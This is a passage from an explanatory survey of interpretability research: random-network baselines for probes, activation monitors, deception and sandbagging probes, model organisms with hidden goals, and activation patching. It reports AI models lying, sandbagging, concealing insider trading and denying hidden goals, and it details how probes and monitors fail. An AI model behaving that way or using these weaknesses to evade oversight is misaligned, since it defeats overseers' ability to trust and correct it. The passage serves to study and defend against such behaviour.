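Laubrock's probes passed the random-label check but did not beat a text-only classifier. On short chat messages, their median AUROC was about 0.83, while a classifier using word frequencies reached 0.89. (Laubrock reports d′, converted here to AUROC.) The random-label check can show that a real pattern links the activations to the labels, but not whether that pattern lies in the wording.

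### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them appeared, by chance, to respond to the emotional content.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Standard methods, including probes, can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Correcting for multiple tests removes only the easiest of these false findings to catch. In the rest, the probe does far better than guessing but no better than it would on an untrained network.

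The paper proposes a statistical test for this. A researcher trains a probe on the real model and records its accuracy, *T*<sub>obs</sub>. The researcher then gives the same architecture random weights, trains a new probe on it, records the accuracy *T*<sub>b</sub>, and repeats this *B* times. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\;T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where the symbol # stands for the number of random networks that match or beat the real one. If three out of 100 did so, the p-value would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual cutoff of 0.05, provided that none of them matches the real model.

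The paper applies the test to three well-known kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies of the model, although the later layers were trending upwards.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies.
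- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160M, another small model, predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. In this test the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and 38% remained after the randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

Probes on random networks do so well because the layers scramble information about the input without destroying it. A review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", even when the weights are random, and a probe can learn the difference.

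If a probe fails the test, its accuracy is no evidence that the model computed the property. The model may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already in the embeddings and can still be read after passing through layers with random weights.

Passing the test shows that training made the property easier to decode than the architecture alone would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this "a low bar". With enough data, a probe can pass by a margin too small to matter. It can also pass because training organised vocabulary in a way that helps the probe, so a text-only comparison is still necessary. The test only compares how well probes can decode a property, so it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

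The choice of random network also affects what the comparison tests. Randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography experiment, tests what the later layers contributed. A developer who reports a p-value should also report which parts of the network they randomised.

### How much the original run adds

Some properties depend on the model as well as the text. For instance, whether a hint changed a model's answer depends on what that model would have answered without it. Activations from the original run should be especially informative about such properties.

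Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this on four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read an anecdote and a hint about the preferred verdict, then had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also ran each case without the hint. They kept only the cases in which the model followed the hint, and labelled a case positive if the model gave the other answer without it.

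Their monitor, a small set of extra weights switched on after the model had answered, was more powerful than a linear probe and could use all of the model's stored internal states. In a preliminary check, the researchers either added a random vector to one model's activations or subtracted it, and the monitor learned to detect which they had done. Nothing in the text indicated which, so the monitor could read information that existed only inside the model.

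They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of the same conversations, always predicting what had happened in the original run.

| Evidence | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The model's own report when asked | 0.64–0.80 |
| Difference in log-probability between the two answers | 0.92–0.96 |
| Activations from a paraphrased conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| Activations from the same text in a different chat format | 0.95–0.97 |
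| Activations from the same text with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Activations from the original run | 0.96–0.98 |

The monitors trained on the original run consistently scored highest, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. That gain is modest but not trivial near the top of the scale, where going from 0.960 to 0.974 would cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4% to 2.6%.

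The study shows that a monitor can work without the model's exact original state. It doesn't show that a monitor can work without the model, or that activations add little to text, because in every altered version the same model processed the conversation again and probably recreated much of its original state. For the comparison with text, Oldfield and colleagues cite experiments by Karvonen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over text-only ones.

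All the methods did worse when paraphrasing the question changed what the model would have said without the hint. The AUROC of the answer probabilities was up to 0.275 lower than in the other cases. Monitors with the original activations often had a comparatively large lead in these harder cases, so an average over easy cases can hide where a white-box monitor is most useful.

Replaying the exact tokens through the model gave nearly the same results as using states saved during the live run. Incident investigators who have the complete transcript and the same version of the model may therefore not need stored activations.

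### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention, like the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". A researcher can push the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes more than it does after pushes of the same size in random directions. A larger change is evidence that the model uses the property. Without one, the model may still use the property, because networks often contain backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Disabling either unit alone doesn't change the output, although the output depends entirely on the two together.

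Laubrock's study shows that probes can decode information from a model's activations that the model makes little use of in its answers. It covers six families of open-weight models, each before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could separate human from AI writing in every model, with a median AUROC of about 0.97 for newspaper passages and above 0.99 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance, and sometimes well below it. Post-training made the answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons. For Gemma 3 12B on textbook summaries, their AUROC fell from about 0.88 to 0.68. The information mostly remained in the activations, although in several models probes at the point where the answer forms also became somewhat less accurate.

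Word counts distinguished AI writing about as well as the probes did, and probes trained on newspaper passages ranked chat messages in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of about 0.35. The models carried stylistic cues that distinguish AI writing within one kind of text but can indicate the opposite in another, so these results don't show that the models represent authorship itself.

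Laubrock's second experiment has a cleaner design. It pairs each true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with a false one that differs in a single fact, so word counts should be of little help. Probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models, but some of these models did not separate them well in their answers. OLMo 2's answers reached an AUROC of only about 0.71, and Apertus 1.5's scored 0.27 because they mostly ranked false statements above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, both models' answers scored at least 0.99.

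To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models. Halfway up the network, copying activations at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, was enough to repair both base models. Copying activations at the statement itself did nothing for Apertus and only partly helped OLMo 2. At a somewhat lower layer, however, copying the statement's activations produced 82% of the repair in OLMo 2, so fine-tuning had also changed how that model encoded the statement. Pushing activations along the direction that separates true from false moved both fine-tuned models' answers the right way but had no clear effect in the base models. The truth was decodable before fine-tuning, but there is good evidence that the answers depended on it only afterwards.

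The choice of training data for the probe was just as important. A probe trained on simple statements without "not" tended to score false negated statements above true ones in both base models, with AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.16. It had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together, which matches the truth of a statement only when the statement has no negation. An overseer who tested the probe only on simple statements would not have found this problem.

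These results suggest that when a probe contradicts a model's answer, the model never learned to connect the information to the question, and is not necessarily lying. Laubrock could create or reverse such a connection with a little training. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data raised the AUROC of its authorship answers to 0.94 on newspaper passages and 0.84 on textbook summaries. The AUROC fell to 0.34 on chat messages, because the cues that mark AI-written news do not reliably identify AI-written chat messages.

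### Signals of correct code

A probe might be less affected by wording if it is restricted to the part of the activations that the model uses to reach its answer. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this idea on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Each model wrote programs and then gave a single "Yes" or "No" verdict on whether each was correct. The researchers tried to predict whether each program was correct and, separately, whether the model's verdict on it was right.

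An ordinary probe predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's programs were correct with an AUROC of 0.886, but a probe on the activations from just before the model began writing did about as well, at 0.891. The second probe was recognising problems on which the model tends to fail, since there was not yet a program in which it could detect errors.

A probe can get a high AUROC just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose nine of ten programs for an easy problem are correct, and one of ten for a hard problem. A probe that gives all the easy problem's programs one high score and all the hard problem's programs one low score has an AUROC of 0.90, counting ties as half, even though it cannot distinguish between programs for the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUROC of the probe that had seen Qwen3-Coder's programs fell to 0.553,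 barely above chance. Such a probe could help a developer decide which problems need more testing, but not which program to keep.

The researchers looked for six directions in the activations that controlled the verdict, meaning that copying their values from one run into another would make the second run give the first run's verdict. They then trained a probe on those six directions alone to predict whether the verdicts were right, and tested it on programs in a different programming language.

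Restricting the probe worked fairly well for Qwen3-Coder. When the language changed, the ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while the restricted probe's fell from 0.758 to 0.728. Probes on six random directions did no better than the ordinary one, so the benefit came from the choice of directions, not from having fewer of them. For gpt-oss, the restricted probe had no advantage. Restricting the probe also did not solve the problem of transfer to a different kind of task. When the researchers trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical coding tasks, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5, worse than the model's own confidence in its verdict.

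In several layers of gpt-oss, the chosen directions controlled the model's verdict but contained almost no usable information about whether it was correct. Copying these directions produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but probes on them scored only 0.52 to 0.58 at predicting whether the verdict was right in a new language, no better than probes on random directions.

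## What probes for deception detect and where they fail

An expert can label data for a misuse probe by reading a request and deciding whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. Deception is harder to label because the text often doesn't show whether the model is being deceptive. If a model gives the wrong date for an event, it may be mistaken, writing fiction on request or lying, and the words can be the same in each case.

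A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Strategic deception, the behaviour that most worries safety researchers, also requires intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper contrasts a dog that has learned to whine at the door because this gets it into the garden with a poker player who bluffs because of what the other players will conclude. Both mislead people, but the dog may have no view about what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably more like the dog.

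Language models also rarely deceive anyone spontaneously, so researchers have to induce deception, mostly in one of four ways.

| Kind of deception | Typical set-up | Why the label is open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the model to give false answers | The model is doing as it was told, and sometimes answers truthfully anyway |
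| Role-play | The model plays a character with a reason to lie | The model may treat the exchange as fiction |
| Strategic concealment | A trading agent acts on inside information, then denies it to its boss | The researchers wrote the whole scenario, so this may be role-play too |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does worse on a test than it could | A poor answer may reflect inability or a trained reflex |

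### From simple lies to insider trading

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe trained on the simpler kinds of deception would detect the more serious ones. One training set told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then followed both instructions with the same factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". The probe saw only the part before the statement became true or false, so it had to rely on the effect of the instruction. The other training set contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

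The researchers then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* acknowledges that the deception in these tests was generally obvious to anyone who read the complete transcript, so the results don't show that a probe can catch deception that a careful reader would miss. The researchers also set the threshold using ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and the probe fired far less on such chat. Apollo Research, the organisation behind the study,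 concedes on its *All Science Papers* page that the probe may partly detect text about deception instead of deception itself. If so, an honest reply could set it off in a situation where the model has a reason to deceive.

When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at UK AISI for *Did you lie?*, they also found that the released code had taken the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary responses, instead of from one average score per response. With the threshold calculated as the original paper describes, the share of deceptive responses the probe caught fell to 73.2%. The AUROCs, which measure how well the probe ranks deceptive responses above ordinary ones, don't depend on a threshold, and another researcher has since reproduced all nine published values from the released scores.

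### One kind of deception or many

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues examined how much the choice of instructions matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the other three factors together explained less than 6%. Results were similar on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, not the content of a statement. However, these percentages depend on how widely they varied each factor, and probes that only detected the instruction would produce the same pattern.

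They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Instruction pair used to train the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on held-out samples | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

Achieving the last figure in practice would require knowing in advance which probe would suit the data. When the researchers generated new test data for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the best three in only eight. Matching a probe to an expected threat therefore helps, though not reliably. Probes trained on part of a test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine cases out of ten, so the activations nearly always contained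 something that separated honest from deceptive responses, but it differed between datasets.

The original probe also raised false alarms on harmless fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions for overt lying scored it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may have been reacting to a conflict between the answer and the role.

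Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, investigated in May why such probes fail, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar tested four hypotheses about how a model encodes deception:

- **A single direction.** All deception shifts the activations the same way, so a probe trained on one kind should work on the others.
- **A subspace.** Deception involves a small set of directions, and a probe needs several of them.
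- **A cone.** Deceptive activations are mixtures of a few basic directions, which can add to one another but not be subtracted.
- **Uncertainty.** The probe really measures how unsure the model is about the next token, which happens to rise or fall when it lies.

The single-direction hypothesis failed because probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception, even when Kumar chose a different layer. Probes restricted to the one direction along which activations varied most reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. The uncertainty hypothesis also failed, because removing everything that uncertainty could explain lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. The subspace hypothesis had little support, since no small set of directions stood out statistically within any one kind of deception, although probes that used at least five directions worked well. Kumar infers that the signal consists of many weak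 features spread across the activations. A linear probe can add up weak features, but it needs training data that shows which ones are reliable.

The style tests support this explanation. On plain text, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar found that across eight unfamiliar styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. After training on four of the styles, the probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four, so they had done worse on the larger model only because their training data was too narrow.

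This recovery covers new styles but not new kinds of deception. The labels are also doubtful because the models sometimes gave the right answer despite the instruction to lie, so between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been. Accounting for these cases did not change AUROC, which suggests that the probes detected the instruction whether or not the model obeyed it.

Kumar left out sandbagging because the models rarely complied with requests to do it. An independent researcher later partly addressed this omission by training probes on Apollo's released role-play responses and testing them on its sandbagging responses. On five open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273.

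A value below 0.5 means that honest responses usually outscore deceptive ones. At 0.157, a deceptive response scores higher than an honest one only about 16% of the time. Reversing the sign of every score would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but an overseer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong. Without them, the monitor would do worse than random guessing, because most of the responses it flagged would be honest.

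In the researcher's test, Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses and the small models only read them, so the small models' activations could at best reflect another model's deception. The datasets also differ in format, since the role-play data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers. In a follow-up on one 3-billion-parameter model, averaging activations over only the last four tokens of each response, and retraining the probe to match, raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577. The reversal therefore depends partly on how activations are averaged and may be weak evidence about deception itself.

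### An audit for sandbagging

Sandbagging matters because developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to test whether auditors could detect it. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three were benign. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives.

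A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than guessing would get on average.

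The probes were more useful than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many of the tests, but the quirks also triggered them in benign models. The blue team struggled to calibrate the probes and explain their scores, so it could not tell which positive results to trust. Training helped most, since a single correct worked example from a test restored both sandbaggers to full performance on that test. Training sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for identifying it.

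The game had only one blue team and a handful of models, too few to establish an error rate for probes. It also isn't clear that a probe for deliberate deception should have fired on the sandbaggers. The red team had trained them directly to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues say that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Detectors trained on sandbagging data can also learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer was sandbagged. This happened in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, where Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors on embeddings of models' written answers. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagged answers came from the same model.

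### The case for white-box lie detection

FAR.AI, a research organisation, took part in the sandbagging game. Drawing on results like these, its deception team argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (March 2026) that reading activations is the most promising way to catch deceptive models.

The team worries most about a model that acquires harmful goals, hides them during evaluation and acts on them after release, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. They argue that a reliable lie detector would expose the model while developers could still retrain it. Developers could then try a training method, see whether it had worked and improve it. Without a reliable detector, a good result on an alignment test might only mean that the model had deceived its testers.

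Black-box monitoring needs a monitor that is both capable and trustworthy, and FAR.AI's team doubts that developers can count on having one. A weak monitor may miss sophisticated misbehaviour, while a strong one may have bad goals; the team trained a model that judged safety accurately except in some transcripts of its own conversations. Some lies are also hard to detect from the text. The team trained another model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any such goal. Someone who read only the denial couldn't tell it was false, although a collection of the model's physics answers might reveal the goal.

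Activations might reveal deception, because a model that lies strategically has to keep track of the truth, keep its story consistent across many situations and judge when it can get away with lying. The team argues that this probably requires a strong internal representation both of the truth and of the fact that the model is concealing it. A model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex, but a reflex would not produce plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour. If the representation exists, a probe can read it. Because the probe uses the model's own knowledge, it needn't be as capable as the model. It also takes little compute to run and has no goals that could lead it to collude.

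If such a detector also worked on answers that the developer wrote for the model, it could check almost anything. For example, a developer could ask the model whether its answer was what a fully informed user would want, write "yes" as the model's reply, and see whether the detector flagged that "yes" as a lie.

The team says that research has not got this far. It accepts that a probe may track the wrong representation, and that probes may generalise worse than language-model monitors, which start with broad knowledge of the world. It calls for much larger and more varied datasets. It also expects ordinary training to put little pressure on models to hide information from probes.

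### Validating a detector without trustworthy labels

Smith and colleagues had already raised the most serious objection to this programme in November 2025. They argued that nobody can currently show that a deception detector works, because researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They did not claim that detectors will fail. Still, a developer would want a probe shown to work before pausing a release because of it.

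Smith and colleagues also question whether deception must have an internal signal that a probe could detect. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents them, because it finds each one through a separate search of possible moves. Deception in a language model could likewise have no internal signal common to all cases. They don't think this exact mechanism is likely in language models, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have a single internal cause. Whether deception has one is an empirical question that can't be settled without labelled examples.

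Role-play makes those labels hard to get. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was addressing a President, and the larger, newer models they asked judged most MASK scenarios implausible as real instructions. The insider-trading test has the same weakness because its prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

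Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. If a dataset labelled that answer a lie, a probe that correctly classified it as honest would be marked wrong.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

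| Workaround | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes are false, and ignore intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the chain of thought | Deception that the model doesn't write about gets labelled honest |
| Train a belief or a habit of lying into a model | Training may change what the model says without changing what it believes |
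| Study misbehaviour that arises naturally | Natural cases have even more possible explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises | Checking this requires examples of strategic deception |

### Replies to the labelling problem

Cooney and colleagues combined two of these workarounds. They trained 13 "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a flaw in order to study it, and kept only the lies that the models' chains of thought revealed. One model acts as though the user is female. It uses feminine endings when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that such beliefs weren't just reflexes, the researchers tested some of the models in situations unlike their training. The gender models built on the newer of two base models applied their trained belief in 78% of these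 cases.

The researchers compared several detectors on these trained lies and on lies the models were instructed to tell. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
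| Probe in Apollo's style | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat. With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo-style probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold separated them barely better than chance. The two probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce the gender behaviour, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 and the Apollo-style probe stayed near chance. The Apollo-style probe therefore couldn't detect this kind of lie even without the training, while training seems to have changed the model in ways that made the other probe less accurate.

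A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues see a circularity that affects the whole field, because researchers must detect a lie in some other way to prove that a model is lying. Every test set therefore consists of lies that at least one method can already detect.

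They distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it only picks up something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach.

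FAR.AI published its own reply, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. The paper set intent aside and tried to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. It trained probes on cases where the conversation itself contains the truth, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it has just used. The labels don't depend on which model reads the conversation, so the same data can train probes for many models. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most transcripts, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows the first reply. The dataset includes both true and false answers to this question after both honest and deceptive replies, so a probe can't succeed just by noticing earlier dishonesty.

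The researchers also used more powerful probes, including a small transformer that reads six layers and every token in the last exchange. They tested these probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the largest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate on steps taken after the agent had begun the secret task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's. Performance was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data, which supports the earlier call for larger datasets.

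The comparison was uneven because the language-model monitors could not see the system prompt with the secret instructions, while the agent had read it, so its activations could carry that information to the probe. An agent that had developed its own goal would have no such instructions to read. The researchers also set each detector's threshold using the test data. In a second benchmark with longer tasks, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to limit false alarms, and a real overseer may not know what to ask about.

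Tests on hidden goals are closer to the labelling problem, because the text alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues took eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study, and had each deny both the goal it had and goals it lacked. The same denial could therefore be a lie from one model and the truth from another. With the chain of thought removed, the probes separated true from false denials with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 for five models. The AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at maths.

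These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but it isn't clear that they required a probe. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probe's 0.908. The test data also included only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so the evaluation is still circular.

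The failures are harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not have believed it was underperforming when they questioned it, and the AUROC did rise to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied this goal to business customers, but only 2% when it gave the same denial to free customers. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, one that in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal.

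That explanation may be right, and a second method of reading activations supported their account of the maths model. But if every missed lie can count as evidence that the model didn't believe it was lying, no test can show that the probe is wrong. Even if the explanation is right, a model questioned before release, in a setting where its harmful goal is inactive, could pass the probe's test and still act on the goal later.

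## How the circuit behind a behaviour is found

FAR.AI's researchers could suggest why their probe missed one model's lies, but they couldn't test that explanation using the probe's scores. A circuit is a testable explanation of how the network produced an output, because researchers can use it to predict what will happen if they alter one of the parts involved. If the prediction fails, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

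### Activation patching

The standard teaching example is a sentence that breaks off early: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task of predicting it indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, does this task.

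The logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Activation patching compares this sentence with an altered one. A common choice, which Neel Nanda uses in the post *Attribution Patching*, is to change who does the giving: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". The experiment has three runs, shown here with invented round numbers:

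1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and saves its activations. The logit difference is 3.5.
2. **Altered run.** The researcher runs the model on the altered sentence. The logit difference is −3.5, because the model now prefers "John".
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the altered sentence again but overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one token with the vector saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual.

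If the patched run gives a logit difference of 1.4, the patch has restored 70% of the gap:

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{altered}}{\text{clean}-\text{altered}}=\frac{1.4-(-3.5)}{3.5-(-3.5)}=0.7$$

That one vector therefore carries much of the information about who gave the drink.

A single patch gives little information, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, notes that researchers usually sweep across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. The example sentence has 14 tokens, so a sweep through 12 layers takes 168 patched runs. Some results follow from the set-up. The two sentences are identical up to the comma, so patching any of the first nine tokens changes nothing. Before the first layer, the only difference is at the tenth token, the repeated name, and patching it restores the clean answer completely. By the end of the network, only patching the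 final "to" has an effect, because the model makes its prediction there. The sweep shows in which layers the information moves from the repeated name to the final "to".

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying altered activations into the clean run. This tests whether the clean activations were necessary for the answer, while the procedure above tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use an invented circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the two words together raises the score for "Prize". If the altered prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron alone restores "Prize", but restoring the copying component alone does not,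 because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency would therefore find just the neuron. Testing for necessity also finds the copying component, because the model loses the answer if either part is broken.

The choice of altered sentence also matters, because patching can only find parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Adapted to the sentence about Mary and John, some of Heimersheim and Nanda's options are:

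| Names in the altered sentence | What has changed | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Who gives the drink | Parts that track which name should come next |
| Alice and John … John | The identity of the receiver | Parts that represent the name itself |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name appears twice | Parts that detect the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names | All the parts involved, without separating their roles |

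None of these would find a component that responds equally to both sentences, such as one that registers that the next word should be a person's name.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues got from a position in the residual stream to a circuit by patching individual attention heads, which move information between tokens independently of one another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 attention layers. They began at the output and worked backwards. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the output with the one it made on a sentence with three unrelated names. This technique, path patching, separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

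Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them directed 59% of their attention, on average, to the correct name. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers simulated each one attending entirely to a single name. That name was then among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers next looked for heads that influenced these three, and continued back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

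| Class of head | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detects at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Induction | Uses that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | Passes the result to the final "to" and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
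| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the usual name movers are out of action |

Together, the heads find the names, exclude the one that appears twice and output the remaining name. A probe could show that the activations contain the answer "Mary", but it would not reveal this procedure.

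Even this well-studied circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads, but the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer. The backup heads also make important components look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 3 points to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.9 points.

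### Edge attribution and pruning

An edge is a connection through which one component's output affects another. Patching edges one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is too slow for a large model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimate the effect of every edge with two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each part of a network affects the output. The score for an edge is

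$$\Delta=(e_{\text{altered}}-e_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

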